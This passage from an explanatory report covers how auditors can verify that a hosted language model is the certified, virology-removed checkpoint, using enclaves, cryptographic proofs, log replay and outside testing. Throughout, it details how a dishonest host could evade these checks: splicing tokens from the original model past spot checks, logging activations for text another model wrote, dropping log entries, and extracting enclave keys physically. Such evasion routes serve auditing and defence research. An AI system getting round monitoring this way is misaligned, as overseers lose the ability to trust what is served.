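| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's main figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for the ordinary processor in the second row. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that processor, partly because it needs a larger rented machine, so it costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. That would be acceptable for an audit, since 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6, but not for a busy endpoint. The team expects a production version on GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

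The protocol lets a developer quantize the model inside an enclave, have the quantized version audited and serve the full one, with an attestation linking the digests of the two. This needs care when the audit is about removed knowledge. The attestation proves that the quantized version came from the full one, but the full one may still be able to answer questions that the quantized one could not.

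The prototype also ran only fixed questions. An auditor of removal will want to run relearning tests inside the enclave too. The protocol allows this because it accepts any test program the parties agree on, but a processor that produces two tokens a second is poorly suited to training. Relearning tests would probably have to wait for the GPU version.

### The overhead on a GPU

Enclaves add far less overhead on hardware designed for them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests from outside the service often miss subtle substitutions, so they turned to enclaves. They served Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without an enclave.

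| Measure | Requests at once | With enclave | Without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% longer |
| Total tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% lower |
| Total tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% lower |

The last row matters most to a commercial host, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. A 3% loss is a weak reason to refuse to attest an 8-billion-weight model. Cai and colleagues see provider adoption as the main barrier, since a host needs suitable hardware and must be willing to offer attestation.

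Their measurements don't extend to models that need several GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the H100's protection, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the links between accelerators from their paper's scope. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that frontier models are too large for a single enclave. The evidence has to cover every additional chip and connection, or the host could alter the computation there.

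### Trust in the chip maker and the operator

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in a few hardware companies. Anyone who holds a manufacturer's signing keys could, in principle, produce a valid report for any measurements without owning the chip. Customers can't inspect how the manufacturer makes the chips or guards the keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from several vendors, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. But secret weights are then held in more than one kind of enclave, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak the weights.

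The manufacturers assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. These include attestation keys, which the attacker can then use to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs.

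Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of the attack being used outside research, and said the software countermeasures the researchers recommend are likely to be expensive.

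The exclusion matters a great deal for the invented developer. If the developer runs the endpoint in its own building, it has physical access to the hardware, and it is also the party whose honesty the customer wants to check.

Engineers have responded by trying to add evidence of the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), revised in March 2026, sets out a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties an enclave to a machine in a known data centre. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the protocol relies on two separate sources of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data centre's operator. Flashbots, which helped design the protocol, adds that Intel has announced its own scheme against physical attacks, called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

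Such proofs help most when the developer rents machines from a cloud company that gains nothing from a substitution, because the developer would then need that company's cooperation to cheat. They help little when the developer owns the data centre, since the second source of trust is then the developer itself. An auditor could reasonably ask for the certified endpoint to run on someone else's hardware.

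More routinely, researchers find flaws in enclave firmware. Reports from machines running the old version are then no longer reliable, even though their signatures are still valid. The list of acceptable software therefore changes with every security update, while the certified weights stay the same. A certificate that fixed both would soon expire or, worse, continue to cover vulnerable machines. It is better to put the weight digest in the certificate and refer to a maintained list for everything else.

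### Other machines and clients that do not check

An attestation describes one enclave. Gloria Z points out that the host could start a second enclave on the same machine with a different model, and the first could not detect it. The developer in the invented case could run the certified model in one enclave for customers who ask for evidence and send all other traffic to the original model, and every attestation report would still be genuine.

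A customer can establish only that a particular connection leads to the certified weights. Cohere's approach extends this to a service with many machines by having the customer's program accept encryption keys only from enclaves that pass the same policy. A request encrypted to such a key is unreadable anywhere else, so the host can't divert it to an unapproved machine. Verifying the endpoint as a whole would require accounting for all the hardware behind it. Gloria Z discusses power and network monitoring for that purpose, but mainly to verify international agreements, and much of it is untested.

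These protections all depend on software on the customer's side that makes the comparison and refuses to connect if the comparison fails. Someone who types a question into an ordinary web page usually has no such software. A verification badge, like the one in Cohere's app, saves people from having to check for themselves, but they then rely on whoever displays it.

Tinfoil lists each model's root digest in a public configuration file. A client that uses this digest as its expected value can confirm that Tinfoil is serving the model it declared. To confirm that this model is the certified one, the client has to take the expected value from the auditor's certificate instead.

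## Proving by cryptography that secret weights produced an answer

An enclave's report is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker and the people with access to the machine. A host can remove the need to trust either by attaching to its answer a mathematical proof that a customer can check on an ordinary computer. This can work even if the host keeps its weights secret. Suppose the developer in the invented case never published the certified weights and only sells access to them through its endpoint.

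### Commitments that hide the weights

The proof has to refer to particular weights without revealing them, so it uses a commitment, which is a published value that fixes a secret. A good commitment is binding and hiding. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment to a list of values as binding if, once it is public, nobody with realistic computing power can produce two different values for the same position that both pass verification. A commitment is hiding if it gives outsiders no usable information about the secret.

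An ordinary digest is binding, because nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, but it is not fully hiding, because anyone who can guess the file can hash the guess and compare. Nobody will guess 8 billion trained weights from nothing, but if the host is secretly running a public model that it quantized with a public tool, an outsider can quantize the likely candidates with the same tool and look for a matching digest. A hidden instruction to the model is short and may be even easier to guess.

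The usual remedy is to hash a long random number, called a salt, together with the secret:

C = H(salt ‖ W)

The developer publishes the commitment C but keeps the salt secret, so an outsider who correctly guesses the weights, W, still can't reproduce C. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design by an independent researcher that has not been peer reviewed, uses 256-bit salts. Song points out that if the salts leaked, outsiders could again test guesses offline. The developer still couldn't switch weights, because the commitment would remain binding.

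Some proof systems reveal a few values computed from the weights each time they use the commitment, so after enough proofs an outsider could solve for the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a system for models with published weights, estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights but can use each commitment for at most 688,127 batches of requests. Song's design has no such limit because it opens the commitment only inside the proof. A developer with a busy endpoint should ask about this limit before choosing a system, because each time a commitment reached it, the developer would need a new one and the auditor would have to check it.

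### What the proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) sets out the statement for a language model. The public part consists of the model's structure A, the input x, the output y and the commitment C. The weights W and the salt r stay secret. The verifier accepts if

there are W and r such that C = Com(W, r) and F_A(W, x) = y

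where Com is the commitment function and F_A(W, x) is the result of running a model with structure A and weights W on x. In words, there are weights that open this commitment and yield this output on this input. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the statement also has to fix the random seed. Sable derives the seed from a number that the client supplies, so the host can't try one seed after another until it gets an answer it prefers.

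The claim that matching weights exist is weak when the commitment is a hash. A digest is far shorter than a model, so almost any digest has some matching file, though nobody could find it. Song therefore requires a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a host can produce an acceptable proof only if it has the matching weights.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it, as a method known as Freivalds' algorithm shows. Suppose the host claims this result:

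```
  A         B           C
1  2      5  6       19  22
3  4  ×   7  8   =   43  50
```

The verifier checks it in four steps:

1. After the host has stated C, choose a random vector, for example v = (3, 10).
2. Compute Bv = (5·3 + 6·10, 7·3 + 8·10) = (75, 101).
3. Multiply the result by A, which gives (1·75 + 2·101, 3·75 + 4·101) = (277, 629).
4. Compute Cv = (19·3 + 22·10, 43·3 + 50·10) = (277, 629) and compare.

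The two results agree. If the host had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given 639 instead of 629. The order of the steps matters, because a host that knew v in advance could have claimed 53 and 47 in the bottom row, which also gives 53·3 + 47·10 = 629.

A host that doesn't know v can get errors past the check only by chance. Suppose the errors in one row are d₁ and d₂, with d₂ not zero. The check misses them only if d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ = 0, and for any given v₁ only one value of v₂ satisfies that equation. If the verifier draws each entry of v from p possible values, the chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/p. Proof systems use finite number systems where this argument holds exactly, and Sable draws its challenges for this part of the proof from about 2¹²⁴ values.

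For 2-by-2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 used to compute the product. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes about 69 billion.

This check still requires the verifier to have B, which in a language model would be the secret weights. Systems such as Sable and DeepProve use a related method, the sum-check protocol. Through a series of random challenges, it reduces the claim about a whole product to a claim about one number computed from each matrix. The host then proves that the number for the weight matrix agrees with the commitment. In Sable, the proof works through the layers this way from the output back to the input. For steps that aren't sums or products, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. The host derives the random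 challenges from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it can produce the proof without messages from the customer.

### Tying the commitment to the audit

Gong and colleagues call the guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the answer to the committed weights and not to any outside reference. The developer could therefore commit to the original model, with its virology knowledge intact, and attach a valid proof to every answer. The proofs support the removal certificate only if the auditor tested the committed weights. Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof does not establish how much computation the host did to produce the answer.

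The auditor can make the link directly because it has the weights. It can compute the commitment with the developer's salt and print the result in the certificate next to the manifest digest. If the proof system first converts the weights to another format, the auditor has to repeat that conversion. Sable's conversion program is deterministic, so the auditor and the developer should get identical results from the same checkpoint.

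A developer can also prove the test results themselves. South, Camuto and colleagues built an early version of this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer runs the model on every test question and produces a proof for each answer, with the same digest of the weights in every proof. A further proof can combine these to show, for example, that the model with this digest answered 26% of the virology questions correctly, without revealing the individual answers. A customer who later doubts an answer from the endpoint can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same digest produced it. This proof can follow minutes after the answer, so it doesn't delay the reply. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) offered similar protocols for audits, accuracy tests and hosted services, and demonstrated them on an image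 model.

In 2024, neither approach was practical for a large language model. The largest language model that South and colleagues measured was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, and the invented model has 32,000 times as many. One proof for nanoGPT took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB file called a proving key. A text generator needs a proof for every token.

Faster proofs wouldn't fix a weak test because, as South and colleagues warn, a proved result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A low score on fixed questions doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Proving that a relearning attempt failed would also require a proof of training, which involves far more computation than answering questions. Schnabl and colleagues avoid the need for such a proof by running audits in enclaves, which requires trusting the hardware.

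### What proofs cost in 2026

Several systems can now handle real language models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every generated token for GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, and for Google's Gemma 3. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can work in parallel. Solberg tested Sable on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion for each token.

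Two methods need less computation because they check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to all intermediate values in a Merkle tree. It then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input, and the verifier recalculates each one. Anchuri and colleagues found that checking isolated values isn't enough, because differences between models tend to appear only in the late layers. Baser and colleagues also have the host commit to intermediate values, but the verifier concentrates on the layers that matter most for the output.

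| Source | Model and hardware | Proving cost | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | Every generated token |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | Every generated token |
| Wang | One layer of width 128, one CPU | 94 seconds | That layer |
| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every generated token, but weights not hidden |
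| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 GPU | About 111 tokens per second | By default, one generated token per 1,024-token window |
| Anchuri and colleagues, on the older zkLLM | A model with up to 13 billion weights | About 15 minutes per proof | A full cryptographic proof |
| Anchuri and colleagues, own method | Llama-2-7B and image classifiers | On the order of milliseconds | Random paths, weights not hidden |
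| Baser and colleagues | LLaMA2 | 0.97% on top of inference | Selected layers |

The rows measure different things. FlashProve processes text in batches of 24 windows, and its rate includes every token in them, but its default proof checks only the choice of the token that follows each window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, by a looser standard. DeepProve's rates reach up to 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128. For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence.

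Producing a full proof still takes many times as long as producing the answer. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the same input, and Song reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. If Sable's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the invented model would need about 23 seconds for 4,096 tokens, which would be practical for selected answers but not for every message. Checking is also slow for an ordinary customer, because a Sable proof for the 32-billion-weight model is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify.

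The methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees, which matters for knowledge removal. Anchuri and colleagues mention that a customer could use their method to check that a certified model is the one in service, but the method is meant to detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the expected one. In the invented case, the developer tried to keep the certified model as close as possible to the original on everything except virology, so the two may produce similar intermediate values on an ordinary question, and the method might not distinguish them. The guarantee in *TensorCommitments* is also statistical. Its success rate depends on which layers the verifier selects, and it relies on a trusted party to set up the system.

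If the developer does publish the weights, the client can also split the work between two servers, as *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes. The client must trust the servers' operators not to collude. It checks the result with information that the model's owner posts alongside the weights, and neither server learns the question. For a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the client needs 179 MB of storage, and the servers do no more work than in ordinary inference.

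### The proof may cover a fixed-point version

Most full proofs don't cover the checkpoint that the auditor tested. Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the additions and on how many requests the server processes together. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so systems such as Sable replace the model with a fixed-point version that uses only integers. Proving the floating-point arithmetic directly could take more than 1,200 times as long, according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026).

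The fixed-point version gives noticeably different answers from the 16-bit original. Solberg compared the most probable next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with that of the original, and they differed at 13.7% of positions. If these differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match in full less than once in a million times. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A host that wants to prove its answers with the fixed-point version therefore has to serve that version instead of the 16-bit checkpoint.

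That version is a quantized derivative of the certified checkpoint, so it needs its own removal test. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test, but general benchmarks like this one don't show whether rounding the weights has brought back suppressed virology knowledge.

The auditor also has to specify exactly which fixed-point version it tested, because two versions with identical weights can behave differently. Across nine models, Yoon and colleagues found that accuracy depended much more on the precision of the intermediate values than on the precision of the weights. The tables that replace steps such as normalization could cause most of the loss, and in several large models, using a finer table for a single operation restored nearly all the accuracy. The certificate should therefore identify the tables and rounding rules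 as well as the weight commitment. If the auditor runs its removal tests on the version it specifies, the tests, the commitment and the service all refer to the same model.

### Spot checks within one answer

Song's design checks ordinary floating-point inference within a rounding tolerance, which avoids the fixed-point version. The host commits to its deployed weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule, then runs its usual software. After each answer, it commits to a record of the intermediate values. A hash of that record selects random pieces of the computation and token choices. The proof shows that each selected piece follows from its recorded inputs, within the rounding error the published rules allow.

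The chance of catching a cheat follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share s of the pieces is wrong and the proof samples k of them independently, each piece with equal probability. One sample misses the wrong pieces with probability 1 − s, and all k samples miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that at least one sample finds a wrong piece is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Song weights the pieces by how much compute they take, so s is a share of the compute when it refers to the computation and a share of the tokens when it refers to the token choices.

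If the selected samples would expose a dishonest host, it can commit again with a new salt and get a new selection before the customer sees anything. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the life of the service and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. With s = 0.5, this requires 104 samples, or 105 after allowing for other errors. The proof draws 315 samples in total, 105 from each of three pools: the work of reading the input, the work of generating the answer, and the choice of tokens. The following table applies the formula to one pool.

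| Share that is wrong | Chance that 105 samples find it | Average attempts before the host succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.998% | About 64,000 |
| 5% | 99.5% | About 220 |
| 1% | 65% | About 3 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 1 |

The default tolerance is 0.5 for both computation and tokens. Song states that the guarantee does not cover a host that skips just under half of the computation in a pool or replaces just under half of the tokens. The samples would still almost certainly catch this, but the table shows how quickly the protection weakens as the changes get smaller.

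Song chose these thresholds to stop hosts from saving money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece of the computation wrong, and a host that replaces only a few tokens saves almost nothing. The design is explicitly not meant to stop a host that has run the full computation from making small changes to the output.

A small change to an answer can defeat the purpose of a removal certificate. Suppose a customer asks the endpoint for a virology protocol, and the certified model can write everything except one crucial step. The developer uses the original model to write that step, which takes up 20 of the answer's 2,000 tokens. The developer then runs the certified model over the finished text, so that all the recorded computation is correct. Because only 1% of the token choices break the sampling rule, the developer can expect a passing proof after about three attempts.

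The host would find it much harder to take the whole answer from the original model. The two models would agree on many ordinary words, so well under half of the tokens might be wrong. But even if only 30% were wrong, a single attempt would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of succeeding.

Stricter thresholds help only up to a point. At 0.1, the proof needs 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much work as at 0.5. To guarantee detection of one wrong token in 2,000 at the same level of security, the host would have to draw about 145,500 samples from the token pool, so checking all 2,000 would take less work. If the customer chose the samples after the host had committed, the host would have only one attempt, but the 20-token change would still go undetected about a third of the time.

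Even the default takes a lot of computation for now. Song's faster prototype took 450 seconds on a GPU to prove one answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights. It used 153 samples, a reduced number that requires a random seed from outside the host. Song also says the proof that this version keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

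## Re-running logged answers on a trusted copy

An auditor that still holds the certified weights does not need such proofs. It can rerun the model on a logged prompt and compare the result with the answer the customer received. In the invented case, the auditor keeps the 16 GB checkpoint it tested, and the developer provides a log of the endpoint's traffic. The check works on the ordinary 16-bit model and takes less computing than generating the answers did. It needs the developer's cooperation, a limitation *From Models to Services* (2026) notes for one such scheme. The comparison is also difficult because an honest host's numbers rarely match the auditor's exactly.

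### From the log to a verdict

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system that logs a model's traffic, re-runs a random part of it and passes suspicious cases to people. Adapted to the endpoint, it has five steps:

1. The host logs every prompt and answer, with the sampling settings, the software version and the seed, a number that determines the sampler's random choices. It may add a compressed record of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computed.
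2. The host publishes a digest of the log, which fixes its contents.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of entries.
4. The auditor runs the certified checkpoint on each one and measures how far the result diverges from the log.
5. The auditor investigates any entry that diverges more than honest runs do.

The auditor doesn't have to regenerate each answer token by token. It already has the full text, so it can feed in the prompt and answer together and get the prediction at every position in a single pass. This also keeps the comparison aligned. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that one different token can make the rest of an answer diverge completely, even if nobody cheated.

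Estimates of the saving vary widely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single pass is three to five times as fast as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with computers that its developers don't control, gives a figure of up to 100 times. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for inference, but this figure is the prompt's share of all tokens, and the checking pass has to process the answer's tokens too. An auditor would be safer assuming that checking each sampled answer takes a fifth to a third of the compute used to generate it.

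### Why honest runs differ

Floating-point rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, bfloat16 can't represent 257, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The differences inside a model are usually much smaller, but the model does billions of additions for every token.

Their order depends on things the customer never sees. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and it chooses its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, partly by batch size. The type of GPU, the software version and how the host splits the model across GPUs also affect the order. In models that send each token through only some of their weights, the other requests in the batch can affect which weights a token uses.

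The model usually still picks the same token, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse the choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a common program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed.

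Batch-invariant computation removes the largest of these causes. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch and wherever it sits among them. SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, both offer a batch-invariant mode, but Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token with it. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the values the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. The guarantee holds only within one set-up, so to get identical bits an auditor needs the same kind of GPU, the same software version and the same fixed values as the host.

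### Comparing tokens

If the set-ups differ, the auditor needs a measure that tolerates rounding. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses the seed for this. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A common sampler then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ the random number and T the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The seed fixes every gᵢ, so the auditor can reproduce them. Suppose the auditor gets these totals at a temperature of 1:

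| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Divergence if the host chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cells | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| tissue | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| bread | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The divergence is the highest total minus the total for the host's token. Rounding could explain the token "tissue" but not "bread". The auditor caps very large values, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with that of known honest runs.

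Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, honest hosts and the auditor picked the same token about 99% of the time, even on different GPUs. A host that had quantized the model to 4 bits still agreed with the auditor 92% of the time, so the method needs many tokens to tell it from an honest host.

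### Comparing activations

Activations carry more information than tokens, since they can differ even when the chosen token is the same. Storing them all would take too much space. In Activation-DiFR, the host multiplies each vector of activations, a, by a random matrix P with only a few rows, and logs the short result. The auditor does the same with its own activations, â, and measures the distance

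d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large gap between the full vectors usually remains visible after projection. Both sides need the same P, but the auditor doesn't need the sampling seed.

The following results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores cover only detectors that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

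| What the host changed | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Different seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

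The paper's main claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, and Activation-DiFR within 2, with a score above 0.999. Those scores include detectors with more false alarms. Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU and varied a lot. It found the change within a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, keeps only the largest activations because rounding disturbs small values more. It records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. A 2,000-token answer from an 8-billion-weight model therefore adds about 16 KB to the log, compared with 16 MB for all the last-layer activations.

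In TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues compared the orders of magnitude of 128 values from the host's run with those from the auditor's. When both ran the same model, at most 28 values disagreed across all the hardware and software combinations tested. When they ran different models, at least 125 did. Adding an instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, above the threshold of 38. But Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect quantization when it uses a single threshold for all models. TOPLOC does detect it with a threshold fitted to each model, though Activation-DiFR reaches the same accuracy with 25 to 75% less data.

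### Answers that another model wrote

A record of activations shows that the certified model computes these values when it reads this text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of reconstructability. In the row for a different seed in their results, the tokens came from the wrong random choices, but this was almost undetectable from the activations. Ong and colleagues accept the limitation. A host could generate text with a smaller model, run the large model over it and log valid activations.

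In the invented case, the original model could write a virology protocol and the certified model could then read it to produce the record. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a host gains nothing from this trick because it still has to run the correct model. That is a good answer when the host wants to save money, but a developer who wants to sell the forbidden answer can easily afford to run both models.

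Token-DiFR is much harder to fool because each token must be one the certified model would pick with that seed. The seed must depend on a number from the customer, as in Sable, so that the host can't search for a seed that suits the text.

An average can still hide a short insertion, such as 20 tokens from the original model in a 2,000-token answer. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which 1% of tokens were picked at random from the two most likely candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average failed to detect it. A version that counted only the most extreme divergences detected it perfectly, but needed 10,000 tokens. Tokens that carry a removed fact should diverge more than a second most likely token does, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

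### How many responses to check

The formula for spot checks within one answer also works across answers. If a host answers a share s of requests from another model, and the auditor recognises every bad response it draws, then n random draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Solving for n at a confidence of 95% gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

| Share of requests from another model | Responses to draw |
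|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures don't depend on how busy the endpoint is, but they do depend on the strong assumption that the test recognises every bad response. If it recognises only a fraction d of them, s·d replaces s in the formula. If d is one half, catching a 1% substitution takes 598 responses.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the limit used in the results above, an honest host has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 responses, the same as the chance of catching a dishonest host. To keep the honest host's risk at 1% for the whole audit, the test may wrongly flag only about one honest response in 30,000. The auditor can't solve this by averaging over all 299 responses, because about 296 of a dishonest host's responses would be genuine and would hide the other three.

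Flagged responses therefore need to be checked again, ideally on the same hardware and software the host uses. Some will have innocent explanations. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and traced much of the divergence at two of them to an older chat template. For a removal certificate, a template difference would still be worth reporting, since the manifest covers the template.

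A developer would also be unlikely to substitute the original model at random. If it sends only virology questions to that model, and they make up one request in 100,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 responses to be likely to include one. The auditor should search the log for prompts on hazardous biology and sample those at a much higher rate. Nearly every response in that group might come from the original model, in which case a few dozen would be enough.

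### Fixing the log before the draw

These numbers hold only if the sample comes from everything the endpoint answered. If the developer can leave entries out, it will leave out the original model's answers, and a sample of any size will miss them. If it can edit entries after learning which ones the auditor has drawn, it can run just those prompts through the certified model and replace the answers.

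Committing to the log first prevents the second trick. The developer can build a Merkle tree over each hour's entries and publish the root before the auditor draws its sample. VeriLLM uses this order, with unpredictable random numbers that anyone can check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the same order to cryptographic proofs, sealing 163 pieces of a computation and then proving five of them.

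A Merkle root can't show that the log is complete. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted logging system that records every message leaving the server, and they allow no answer out without a matching request. That assumption is reasonable for a company watching for thieves on its own servers, but here the company itself is under suspicion. One remedy is to give each customer a signed receipt for the prompt and answer, since a receipt that matches no log entry is evidence of an omission. The auditor can also pose as an ordinary customer, ask virology questions and check that they appear in the log.

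### Telling the certified model from the original

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested deviations caused by quantization, wrong settings and bugs. Ong and colleagues compared different models, but these came from separate training runs or differed in size. They warn that slight updates from fine-tuning are "significantly harder" to detect. The certified model is such an update, because it should differ from the original only on virology.

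The original and unlearned models may well choose the same tokens on a question about French history. Karvonen and colleagues treat such a sample as effectively legitimate, since the customer got what the right model would have written. On a virology question, the divergence should be large because unlearning should have changed the model's behaviour. But it may be small if the original model was also trained to refuse such questions, because two refusals can match word for word.

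Ordinary prompts could therefore require far more text. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so if the original model's average divergence were a tenth of a 4-bit copy's, the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many tokens, or 30,000 instead of 300. No single answer is that long, so the auditor could detect a host that always used the original model but couldn't judge individual answers.

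The auditor can measure this before it signs the certificate, if the developer gives it supervised access to the original model. The original would answer three sets of prompts, on everyday subjects, harmless biology and the removed virology, and the auditor would score the answers as if they came from the endpoint. It would score honest answers from the certified model on several kinds of GPU in the same way. For each set, it would then calculate d in the sampling formula, which is the share of the original's answers that the test detects at a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000. The test should include answers that the original wrote and the certified model then processed, since a careful cheat would produce the log that way.

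Batch-invariant serving could make the statistical part unnecessary. Xin and colleagues replayed seeded runs bit for bit on models with up to 70 billion weights, and a single pass over the finished text gave the same bits. A slight change to the weights should alter the last bits of most token probabilities. A host could then log an ordinary digest of those probabilities, and one answer about French history would be enough to expose the original model. If the customer's seed also fixed every token, the host couldn't pass off text generated by the original.

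## Testing a hosted model from outside

Enclaves, proofs and replayed logs all need the host's cooperation. Someone who can only query the endpoint can still compare its answers with those of a reference copy, which is a copy of the certified checkpoint running on a machine they trust. In the invented case, the developer has published the weights, so any customer with a suitable GPU can run a reference copy.

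The tester uses a two-sample test, which means collecting many answers from each side and checking whether the two collections could plausibly have come from the same model. Comparing answers one by one doesn't work because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Without the log and the seed, a customer can't repeat those choices, so two copies of the same model will usually word the same answer differently.

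Such a test can flag an honest host or miss one that is running something else. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an honest host, which the tester sets in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of flagging a host that is running something else. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5% is worthless, because flagging one host in twenty at random would work just as well.

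### Counting matching tokens

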